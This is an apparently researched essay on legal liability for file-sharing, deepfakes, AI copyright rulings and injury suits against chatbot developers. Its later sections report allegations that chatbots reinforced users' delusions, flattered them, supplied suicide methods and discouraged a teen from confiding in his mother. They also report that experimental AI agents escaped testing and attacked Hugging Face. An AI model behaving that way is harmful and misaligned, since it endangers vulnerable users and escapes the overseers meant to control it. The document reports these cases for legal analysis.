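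A Swedish reform suggests how the two French findings could both be true. In April 2009, Sweden made it easier for copyright owners to identify file-sharers. In *Piracy and Music Sales*, Adermon and Liang (2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that internet traffic fell by 16 per cent and music sales rose by 36 per cent in the first six months. The effects then almost disappeared, probably because few people were caught.

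### The chance of being caught and the size of the penalty

If 20 million Americans shared music in a given year, and the companies sued 7,000 of them and collected $4,000 from each, the average sharer faced an expected cost of $1.40. To raise that cost to $100, the companies would have had to collect about $286,000 from each defendant or sue 500,000 people a year.

The two options deter equally in theory, but the first fails in practice because most people can't pay. In 2007 a jury awarded $222,000 against Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman, over 24 songs, and after years of appeals she said she couldn't pay it. People also tend to ignore a remote risk, however bad the outcome. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, a review of research on crime, Nagin (2013) concluded that the chance of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment.

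Hadopi, however, detected millions of people, but there was no penalty for the first two detections. The French site Next INpact calculated in 2020 that courts had imposed only about €87,000 in fines in a decade, while the agency had cost about €82m. For detection to deter people, it has to have some consequence and be hard to avoid by switching services, which Telegram users can do as easily as French file-sharers could.

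For South Korea, this suggests that raising the maximum sentence for viewers from three years to five would achieve little. More undercover investigations, with arrests that pupils hear about, would probably achieve more, but the number of users makes enforcement difficult. In August 2024 the newspaper Hankyoreh reported on a single Telegram channel, with about 220,000 members, that turned photos into fake nudes. In the year to October 2026, Korean police arrested 3,430 people for online sex crimes of every kind, a number equal to less than 2 per cent of the channel's membership.

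File-sharers were also easier to catch than viewers are, because their computers openly offered songs to strangers, while someone who only watches a video in a private chat offers nothing. But a teenager may fear a police visit about a sexual offence far more than a record buyer feared a €150 fine, so a small chance of being caught could be a stronger deterrent.

### Content that is wrong to have

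Punishing people for viewing or keeping content is easiest to defend when the content is illegal in itself. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to keep a child abuse image, most people can recognise one, and looking at it is part of the harm. The law can therefore ban possession whatever the owner's intent, with narrow exceptions for people such as investigators.

A sexual deepfake of an adult fits this description less well, because the same picture is lawful if the adult agreed to it. A pirated song fits even less well, because it sounds the same as a legal copy and the harm is a lost sale, which the listener can make up for by paying.

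The approach fits worst where content does harm only when somebody uses it. Suppose 10,000 people read instructions for making a poison, and one of them poisons someone. The others may be students, novelists or doctors, and their reading hurts nobody. An offence of reading the instructions would make them all suspects to reach one person who is already planning a much more serious crime.

In Britain, a person who views information online that is likely to be useful to a terrorist can go to prison for up to 15 years, under a 2000 law that Parliament extended in 2019. The law has a defence for anyone with a reasonable excuse, including journalists and academics. This defence is necessary because the police can't tell from the information alone why a person wanted it. They then have to investigate the person's purpose, often with little to go on beyond what else that person has read.

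## Copyright rulings on who makes the copy

When a chatbot reproduces most of a song's lyrics, the user has requested the copy, the deployer has delivered it, and the developer has trained the model on the lyrics. Record companies once pursued listeners, and France's Hadopi agency sent them warnings, but the owners of songs and film characters have mostly sued AI companies. Courts have therefore had to decide whether the user, the deployer or the developer made the copy.

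The answer matters because copyright law treats copiers more harshly than helpers. If someone copies a protected work without permission, a court can usually order them to stop, even if they were careful and didn't know about the copy. Someone who merely helps another person copy is liable only under extra conditions, which differ between countries and became much harder to meet in the United States in 2026.

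### Nine German lyrics

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. A regional court in Munich ruled mostly for GEMA on 11 November 2025. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were or how its chorus went. ChatGPT didn't search the web, so the words had to come from the model. Some answers mixed real lines with invented ones, but the judges could still recognise the songs. They held that copyright protected even a 15-word passage from Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer".

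The judges rejected OpenAI's argument that its models contain no lyrics, only patterns learned from the whole of the training data. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained the models on these songs, and the lyrics were too long and complex for the models to have reproduced them by chance. The judges concluded that the models must hold the lyrics in a form that a user can recover. European law covers copies "in any form", and an MP3 file counts as a copy of a song although it discards part of the sound and stores the rest as numbers. The judges saw no reason to treat a model's parameters differently, even if nobody can locate a particular song in them.

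European law also lets developers copy works to analyse them for patterns, which it calls text and data mining. The court accepted that this exception can cover assembling the training data. But it held that retaining whole lyrics in a model goes beyond analysing them, so the exception didn't cover those copies.

OpenAI also blamed the people who typed the prompts. To show that a user can provoke an output, it gave the chatbot a riddle with 13 questions, including the result of six times six and the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. Together, the answers formed two lines from "Atemlos" and two from "36 Grad". The judges agreed that a user could control an output this way, but thought the riddle only showed how different it was from GEMA's short questions.

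Under German law, the copier is the person who controls the act of copying. OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and run the service, while GEMA's prompts contained almost none of the lyrics. The judges distinguished OpenAI's service from online services that record internet radio, where the customer counts as the copier, because OpenAI's models already contained the lyrics and a recording service has no songs of its own.

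This test is sensible because it depends on who supplied the protected material. A user who pastes in a whole lyric and asks the chatbot to repeat it has supplied the lyric, but if the user types only the title, the model has supplied it. The same reasoning would count against xAI over the bodies that Grok added to women's photos.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop the copying, disclose its revenue from it and pay damages that the parties will calculate later. Each further violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. Klos (2025), in *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*, expected the commercial effect on OpenAI to be manageable. OpenAI had already withdrawn one of the two models from ChatGPT in Germany. The company appealed, and the appeal was still open in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

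### When the prompt contains the lyrics

The same court decided a harder case on 31 July 2026. Suno's service generates finished songs, and GEMA sued it over the music of six hits, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". According to LG München I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers pasted the full original lyrics into the service and added the title and a style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". For each song, they entered identical prompts between 4 and 176 times and chose the result that showed the copying most clearly.

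According to the law firm CMS, Suno argued that the recordings came mainly from these prompts. The judges replied that the prompts contained nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm, which GEMA accused Suno of copying. They also held that repeating an unchanged prompt doesn't steer the result.

That seems right about who supplied the tune, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users would get a copied tune. Suno makes two recordings from each prompt, so 176 prompts produce 352. A free user, who can make ten recordings a day, would need about five weeks to make that many. GEMA said that its other attempts had also produced infringing music, so these figures don't imply that only one recording in 352 was a copy. But a court would need to know the rate of copying to assess the damages or the quality of a filter.

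In July 2025, before either ruling, Feng proposed a different approach in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*. Feng argues that a company running a generator resembles a website that hosts other people's posts, because the system produces output that no one at the company chose. Feng would normally hold the company liable only if it is careless, for example if the copyright owner tells it about an infringing output and it doesn't prevent a recurrence. Feng's main concern is that direct liability would require companies to check every output, which may be technically impossible or far too expensive.

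The concern is reasonable, but the comparison with a website is weak, because a developer chooses its training data and can test whether the model repeats it, while a website operator can't know what a stranger will upload. Feng would also exempt developers that supply models to businesses or release them openly, even after a copyright owner complains. Nobody would then have a legal reason to remove a memorised song from an open-weight model.

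### A London model without copies

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped much of its case by then. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, it dropped its claim about training because the claim lacked a connection with the UK, and its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* adds that the court no longer had to decide a related claim about Getty's database.

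The remaining question was whether Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into Britain by offering the model there. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy. But as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the evidence was that the model's parameters had never contained or stored Getty's pictures. Training on a picture was therefore not enough to make the finished model a copy of it.

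Stability lost on other points that could matter on appeal. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that offering the parameters for download in the UK counted as importing them. The judge also found that, if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability would have known or had reason to know it, partly because its staff had discussed Getty's watermarks appearing in generated pictures. Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. If the Court of Appeal decides that the model was an infringing copy, the findings on importation and knowledge would help Getty.

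The two courts could both be right about their facts, since a model may memorise a famous chorus but not a stock photo. They also defined a copy differently. The Munich court required only that a user could recover the work from the model, while the London judge looked for a copy stored in it.

The difference matters most for open-weight models. If a model contains copies, each download creates more of them, and the developer can be liable without anyone entering a prompt. A filter on the developer's own website wouldn't remove the copies from the model. GEMA likewise argued that Suno's safeguards addressed only the outputs, not the songs in the model. For songs, the Munich rule, unlike the London rule, would therefore give developers the reason to retrain that they lacked in the worked example.

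The EU's Court of Justice may settle what European law requires in *Like Company v. Google*, in which a Hungarian news publisher complains that Google's chatbot reproduced and summarised its articles. Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case* explains that a Budapest court has asked whether training a language model and producing its outputs count as reproduction. Hong reported for Courthouse News that at the March 2026 hearing, Google's lawyer accepted that a statistical system can't completely rule out repeating existing text, but said there was no evidence that this model had repeated specific articles.

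Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* dates the opinion of the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, to 3 November 2026. The judges usually rule some months after such an opinion and don't have to follow it. Their ruling will bind German courts but not British ones.

### Two Ultraman cases in China

Chinese courts faced the same question over Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. A user asked a website that sold AI-generated pictures for Ultraman and got pictures very like the original. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held the website liable for reproducing and adapting the character, although the website used another company's model.

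The court then asked whether the site had taken reasonable care, because damages depended on fault. It relied on China's 2023 rules for generative AI services and found that the site had no channel for complaints, no warning to users about infringement and no label on its pictures. A label seems unlikely to stop anyone from copying Ultraman, so these duties probably do little to prevent the harm. The site had begun to block the name "Ultraman", but users could still get pictures of him by typing "Tiga", the name of one version of the character. The court's more useful order was to filter prompts well enough that ordinary ones would no longer produce similar pictures.

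The court awarded the licensee 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) of the 300,000 it had sought. It refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data because the defendant had no training data. Holding only the deployer liable has a limited effect, since every other website using the same model could still produce Ultraman until someone sued it too.

In the Hangzhou case, users of an image platform had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train a LoRA, a small add-on file that adapts a model to a particular subject, and had shared it with other users. Feng reports that the platform's basic model couldn't produce a specific image of Ultraman from his name alone, but with the add-on it did so consistently.

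The Hangzhou courts treated the users as the copiers and the platform as their helper. A platform could normally wait for a complaint before acting, but the appeal court held this one to a higher standard and found it liable even without a complaint. The add-on made the outputs predictable, so the platform was better able to recognise and prevent them, and other users could keep reusing the same file. The damages were again small, at 30,000 yuan.

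This reasoning makes more economic sense than a rule that depends only on complaints, because removing one add-on prevents all the pictures that people would have made with it, and a file named after a famous character is easy to find. The reasoning is harder to apply to an obscure artist's style or an add-on with a misleading name. It could also cover a model-sharing site that hosts files for imitating a real woman, but the site would be less likely to recognise her than a famous character.

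### What Cox means for companies that run models

American law has moved in the opposite direction. Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) reports that a monitoring firm working for Sony Music sent Cox Communications, an internet provider with millions of subscribers, more than 163,000 notices in about two years. Each notice identified a subscriber who had allegedly shared music illegally. Cox kept serving most of those subscribers, and a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered the damages recalculated but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement.

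On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* explains that a provider must have intended infringement to be liable, and that merely continuing to serve people it knows are infringing isn't enough. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Internet access has many lawful uses, so Cox's service wasn't tailored to piracy. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but wanted to keep an older rule that a material contribution to infringement could be enough for liability.

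The decision makes the question of who counts as the copier far more important. Suppose a studio tells a general-purpose image service 1,000 times that particular customers are using it to make pictures of the studio's characters, and the service does nothing. If the customers count as the copiers, *Cox* probably protects the service. If the service counts as the copier, it can be liable for the first picture, before it has received any notice.

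A 2008 ruling by a federal appeals court in New York gives deployers some support. The case concerned a system that let cable customers record programmes on the computers of their provider, Cablevision. The court held that the customer who pressed "record" made the copy, because direct copying requires some deliberate act. A deployer could argue that a prompt is the same kind of act. But Cablevision's customers got back the programme they chose, whereas a person who types "Elsa" supplies only a name and the model generates the face, dress and hair. The Munich judges drew much the same distinction between ChatGPT and a radio recorder.

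In the Suno case, those judges also thought Suno would be a direct infringer under American law because of its "material contribution" to the outputs. An American court may not accept this reasoning, since material contribution comes from the law on helping others infringe, and the majority in *Cox* had just held that it wasn't enough to make a helper liable.

*Cox* leaves some other routes to liability open, including vicarious liability, which applies when a company has the power to stop an infringement and profits directly from it. The appeals court had rejected that claim against Cox, but it could be stronger against a generator that advertises famous characters to win subscribers. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, Perkins Coie expects most providers to keep following the copyright safe harbour for extra protection. The safe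 harbour will help deployers less than ordinary platforms, because its hosting provision covers material that users store on a service, and a generated picture doesn't fit that description well. Feng makes a similar point about the EU's exemption for hosts.

The rulings placed liability as follows.

| Case | What supplied the protected material | Who was liable | What the claimant had to show |
|---|---|---|---|
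| GEMA v. OpenAI | The model | OpenAI, as copier | Recognisable lyrics from simple prompts |
| GEMA v. Suno | The model, for the music | Suno, as copier | Recognisable music from open-ended prompts |
| Guangzhou | Another company's model | The website, as copier | Similar pictures, and carelessness for damages |
| Hangzhou | An add-on trained by users | The platform, as helper | Failure to meet a higher standard of care |
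| Cox v. Sony | Subscribers' own files | Not Cox | Intent, which Sony couldn't prove |

### The studios and Midjourney

In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, the developer of a popular image generator, in Los Angeles. Warner Bros. Discovery brought a similar suit that September. The studios say that subscribers can get a detailed picture of a character such as Darth Vader or Shrek just by naming him. They accuse Midjourney of copying the characters directly, both in training and in the pictures it delivers. They also claim secondary liability as an alternative, but *Cox* has since made that claim much weaker.

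The studios also argue that Midjourney could block their characters, since it already blocks nudity and violence. Warner alleges that the company refused for a time to animate some copyrighted images, then lifted the restriction. If true, this is good evidence that a safeguard was practical, but it doesn't show who makes the copy, because a company may be able to prevent an act that someone else commits. Midjourney replied to Disney and Universal that training on their films is fair use, the American copyright exception for uses such as commentary and parody.

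American law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, without proof of any loss. Disney and Universal listed about 150 works, so they could receive at most about $22.5m. That is less than a month's revenue for Midjourney, which made $300m in 2024 according to their complaint. The maximum depends on the number of works infringed, so it is the same for one picture of a character as for a million. A court order to stop infringing would probably affect Midjourney more than the damages.

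### Filters, promises and licences

Companies began to respond well before the first rulings. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to pay the legal costs of business customers who faced copyright claims over the output of its AI assistants. Google made a similar promise in October and OpenAI in November. These indemnities move liability from the customer to the developer, the reverse of the clause xAI is using against one of its users. Feng notes that Microsoft's and Google's promises apply only if customers meet conditions such as using technical filters. So the developers accepted the risk in exchange for some control over it. They presumably wanted to reassure large customers, and they gave users of free services no such protection.

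Filters followed lawsuits more closely. Music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 because its chatbot Claude reproduced lyrics. In January 2025 the two sides agreed that Anthropic would keep its safeguards against this and apply them to new models. Two months later, the judge refused to stop Anthropic from training on lyrics while the case continued. Stability ended a claim about outputs without a ruling by blocking Getty's prompts. Disney didn't have to sue Character.AI, whose users could talk to chatbots based on fictional characters. The company removed the ones Disney complained about in a September 2025 letter.

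OpenAI changed course on copyright within days of launching a new version of its video app, Sora. At launch on 30 September 2025, copyright owners had to ask OpenAI to exclude their characters. Videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu spread within hours. On 3 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that owners would get more control, closer to a system that requires their consent first, and that OpenAI hoped to share revenue with them. The film studios' trade association published its complaint three days after this announcement, so the complaint didn't cause the change. More likely reasons are the threat of a lawsuit like the one against Midjourney and OpenAI's wish to sign licences with the same studios.

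Blocking a character's name only partly works, because the words "videogame" and "plumber" can be enough to get Nintendo's Mario from an image model. Feng points out that a filter that compares outputs with the training data can miss copies that aren't identical, and that a single instruction may get around it. Such a filter also can't recognise a lawful parody. A cautious company that blocks every picture of Mickey Mouse will also block a cartoonist's parody of Disney.

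Some disputes ended in licences. Universal Music settled with Udio, a music generator similar to Suno, in October 2025, and Udio stopped letting users download their songs. Warner Music reached agreements with Udio and Suno the next month. In December, Disney and OpenAI announced a deal covering more than 200 characters. GEMA wants licences too. It offered AI companies a licensing model before it won either case, according to its *Europe’s first AI policy lawsuit*. Its *Court rules in favour of music creators* says that Suno didn't answer its repeated requests. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music* reported that Suno was considering its options after the ruling, including an appeal.

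Licences pay owners and let users keep a popular feature, but only large companies can afford many of them. Licences can also change the product in ways users dislike. Udio's customers, for example, lost the ability to download songs they had made, including songs that didn't copy anyone's work.

### The payment for pirated books

The largest payment concerned how a developer obtained its training data and had little to do with what users saw. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 over books used to train Claude. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) explains that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held in June 2025 that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 books, or about $3,000 per book. The Rio Times'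 *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

Statutory damages explain the size of the settlement. A jury could have ordered Anthropic to pay between $750 and $150,000 a book, or about $360m to about $72 billion in total, and few companies would take that risk.

The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to retrain Claude or change its answers, and it didn't settle any claims about outputs. Anthropic had begun buying and scanning printed books months before the authors sued, so the lawsuit can't have caused that change. The lawsuit may have discouraged other developers from using pirate libraries, but outsiders can rarely see where training data comes from.

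Claims about outputs, by contrast, have produced little money so far but have quickly and visibly changed what services will generate. This is partly because blocking a list of lyrics takes some engineering, while removing a book from a trained model may require retraining it.

The two kinds of claim still affect each other. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* didn't show that Claude had given users infringing text, and the judge said the case would have been different if they had. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case about books, even prompts designed to extract the text produced no more than about 50 words. The Munich judges used this contrast when they refused to let Suno rely on fair use for its training in the United States. A developer therefore has a reason to filter outputs even if it worries only about its training data. For the same reason, we can't assume that companies added every filter because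 of claims about outputs.

### Why deepfake victims rarely get the same results

Sora is an apparent exception to the idea that companies protect studios better than people. At launch, it required living people to agree before users could put them in a video, while studios had to opt out. But OpenAI chose to protect people's likenesses. When a company makes a worse choice, as X did with Grok, the people pictured have much less power than a studio to change it.

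Section 230 doesn't cover copyright claims, which helps explain why X acted on copyright reports in the audit but ignored reports of nudity. Copyright owners can also claim statutory damages, while most deepfake victims outside California have to show the losses the picture caused.

A woman who took the original holiday photo herself usually owns its copyright. In the United States, she can claim statutory damages only if she registered the photo before the infringement began or within three months of publishing it, and hardly anyone registers holiday photos. If a friend took the picture, the friend owns the copyright.

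The *Bartz* settlement covered only books that met certain conditions, including timely registration. A large publisher with complete records could therefore claim for its whole catalogue, while a self-published novelist who had never registered a book got nothing. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but many were duplicates, so the number of copies left out of the settlement overstates how many authors went unpaid.

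Registries also make copyright infringement easier to prevent. GEMA keeps a database of its members' works, so a developer can compare outputs with a list of songs. No comparable database holds the faces of all the women who don't want fake nudes made of them, and most women wouldn't want to be in one. A sexual picture may also be lawful for one user and abusive for another, while a song's owner is the same whoever requests it.

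Copyright owners also tend to have more money and litigation experience than people who sue over fake nudes. Sony could pay a firm to send 163,000 notices. GEMA had songwriters sign additional agreements to remove doubts about its right to sue, and it reused the evidence about memorisation from its first case in its second. Someone who sues over a fake nude usually does it once, with a lawyer who may never have handled such a case, and she may have to attach her name to the picture.

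A studio can also end a dispute by selling a licence. OpenAI and Disney both stood to gain from one, which makes it easier for a company to concede. Most deepfake victims don't want to be paid for more pictures. They want the company to give up whatever it earns from the pictures, and it has less reason to agree unless a court or regulator can force it.

The Munich case against OpenAI is a small example of how the law can treat works and people differently. GEMA's copyright claim succeeded without proof that the nine lyrics had harmed anyone. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA also claimed the chatbot had violated the real songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The court dismissed that claim. It was much less serious than a deepfake victim's claim, so its failure doesn't mean that a deepfake victim would lose in Germany.

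Victims could gain some of these advantages. San Francisco's city attorney already brings repeated cases for victims who couldn't afford their own, and StopNCII shares codes between platforms to identify known pictures. An organisation that could sue for thousands of victims, as GEMA does for songwriters, would spread the legal costs and keep individual names out of the news.

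## Injury suits against chatbot developers

Families sue over chatbot text that somebody read and acted on, whereas music publishers sue over copied lyrics. The families' cases usually involve no distributor, because the chatbot answers the prompter privately. The prompter is often the victim, so most claims are against the developer, which usually also runs the chatbot.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

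Character.AI is an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Over the following months he withdrew from his family and quit his school basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with one of the characters.

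His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in October 2024. She claimed that the app was defective and lacked warnings, and that the defendants were negligent and deceived users with characters that insisted they were real people.

Judge Anne Conway let almost all of these claims proceed in May 2025. In *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), she took Garcia's allegations as true, as judges do at that stage, so she decided only that Garcia would have a case if she could prove them. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell and not at his mother.

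The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment, arguing that users have a right to receive what the characters say. Conway accepted that the company could make this argument for its users. But the company had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining why a language model's output expresses anyone's ideas. She was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

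Garcia's lawyers went further in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), writing that the outputs "are not protected speech", a question Conway had left open. The free-speech group FIRE, by contrast, called her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and pointed out that the First Amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades.

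Google's role matters for any developer whose model another company deploys. In 2021, Google cited its safety policies in refusing to release a chatbot that Shazeer and De Freitas had built there. They left to found Character Technologies. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders. Google told reporters that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

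Garcia alleged that the model behind the app was originally built at Google and that the app couldn't have run without Google's specialised chips. Conway held that, if this was true, Google could be liable like a firm that supplies a faulty part for another company's car. Garcia also accused Google of aiding the app company's wrongdoing, a claim that requires Google to have actually known about it. Google's employees had written about the dangers of Google's own chatbot, and Conway thought this could show such knowledge.

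She added that Google would not be a parts supplier merely because the company used technology that Google had made public. That should reassure people who publish research more than it reassures developers of open-weight models, because a downloaded model becomes a working part of the finished app.

The founders stayed in the case for a procedural reason. Garcia conceded that Florida's ordinary rules gave the court no power over them, but argued that the company was their alter ego. The founders hadn't submitted evidence against that theory, so Conway refused to dismiss them from the case but let them try again after 90 days.

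According to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026), the parties settled the case and four related suits in principle in January 2026, on confidential terms and without admitting liability. No jury heard the case, so Conway's order remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which does not bind other judges.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the later suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to draft a note, while OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT pointed him towards help more than 100 times, a figure quoted in AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*.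 Both accounts could be accurate if the chatbot recommended a crisis line and then continued the conversation.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought twelve cases together so that one court could handle their common questions. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused every case until a new judge took over. *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026) reports that in August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still settling which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs.

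In some of the suits, a user harmed someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Her estate's case is among the twelve. His own estate sued separately in federal court, and The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a judge ruled in April 2026 that her estate's case was not grounds for dismissing his. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) was filed the same month for a woman whose stalker used ChatGPT. Another woman is suing over a mass shooting at Florida State University.

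Others concern medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents whose daughter died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication.

State governments have sued too. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, especially to parents, and of collecting children's data without proper consent, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Like Virginia's case against X, these suits don't require the state to show that a particular answer injured a particular person.

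| Suit | Who was harmed | Latest known position, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia | User aged 14 | Settled |
| Raine | User aged 16 | Awaiting trial in the San Francisco group |
| Adams's estate | Mother of a user | Awaiting trial in the San Francisco group |
| Soelberg's estate | User | Continuing in federal court |
| Jane Doe | Woman stalked by a user | No ruling known |
| Florida State shooting | Woman suing over a user's attack | OpenAI asked for dismissal in September; no ruling known |
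| Epilepsy death | User | Filed in October; no ruling known |
| Nine states | Consumers, particularly children | Pending in nine state courts |

### California's suit over escaped agents

*The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, which the state's attorney general filed in mid-November 2026, concerns the actions of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) rather than a chatbot's advice. In July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got onto the public internet during testing and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, for about two and a half days. The state alleges that hundreds of agents took part and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

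No outside prompter was involved, and OpenAI had not released the models. The state is suing under its unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance. It wants an injunction, civil penalties and abatement (an order to remove the danger), but not damages for Hugging Face. The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, or $200,000 for 80 incidents if a court counted each one once. As in the states' suits over Grok, an injunction would probably matter more than the penalties.

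### Is an answer a defective product?

A plaintiff in a product liability suit has to show that there was a product, that it was defective or lacked a warning, and that this caused their injury. A negligence claim also requires a duty of care.

Strict liability applies to products, and courts have usually refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, holding that the book's contents weren't a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which courts do treat as products, because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass. A chatbot's general explanation of epilepsy drugs resembles the encyclopedia, but a day-by-day schedule for one patient seems closer to the chart.

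Conway avoided the problem by separating design from content. She treated Character.AI as a product when considering Garcia's complaints about features, such as missing age checks or characters that stuttered like nervous people, but not when considering complaints about the ideas in the characters' messages. The plaintiffs in the San Francisco cases have followed this approach, attacking ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, its humanlike manner, and its tendency to agree with users and prolong conversations.

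The division is harder to apply to a language model than to Lyft's driver app, one of Conway's examples. A distracting button is separate from any message, but a model's tendency to flatter people exists only in the words it produces. A defendant can argue that the claim is therefore about those words. The plaintiff can reply that nobody at the company chose them, and that the company chose to train a model that flatters.

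A plaintiff also needs more than one terrible conversation to prove a defect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 99.9 per cent of a million people got a good answer, 1,000 a week would still get a bad one. A jury has to decide whether a feasible change would have reduced the number of bad answers without doing greater harm. Refusing to discuss suicide at all would prevent some dangerous answers but might also turn away people who have nobody else to talk to. A change that ends a long conversation after hundreds of warnings is easier to defend.

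A failure-to-warn claim depends on who would have read the warning. Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the risks, and Conway accepted this as enough for the claim to proceed. An adult who sees a general notice every day that AI makes mistakes will probably ignore it. A specific warning, such as one that the chatbot tends to agree with delusions, might work better, but someone who is already delusional may not believe it.

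### Duty to users and to strangers

People generally don't have to prevent a stranger's suicide unless they have taken custody of him, as a hospital does. Conway found no such custody but relied on a broader Florida rule that someone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take reasonable care. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the risks when they released the app.

A developer might also take on a duty by offering protection. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for negligent undertaking, which applies when someone starts to protect another person and does it carelessly. If courts applied this rule too broadly, they would punish OpenAI for having crisis responses at all, as a court once punished Prodigy for screening messages. Courts can limit this problem by requiring proof that the victim relied on the safeguard or that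 the safeguard made things worse.

Duties to third parties are harder to establish. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who should know that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. OpenAI isn't a therapist, but Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports Jane Doe's allegation that the company knew her stalker was dangerous. If she can prove this, her case is stronger than one based on a risk that only software could have found among hundreds of millions of users.

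OpenAI says that it couldn't have known what the Florida State gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A wide duty to warn, under which a company could be liable for every missed threat, would give it reason to read more private conversations and report more innocent people, including novelists and patients describing intrusive thoughts.

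### Would it have happened anyway?

According to the petition in the San Francisco cases, ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect and its users were typical, we would expect about 9,500 of them to die by suicide each year, and some would have discussed suicide with the chatbot beforehand. Such a conversation is therefore weak evidence on its own that ChatGPT contributed to a death.

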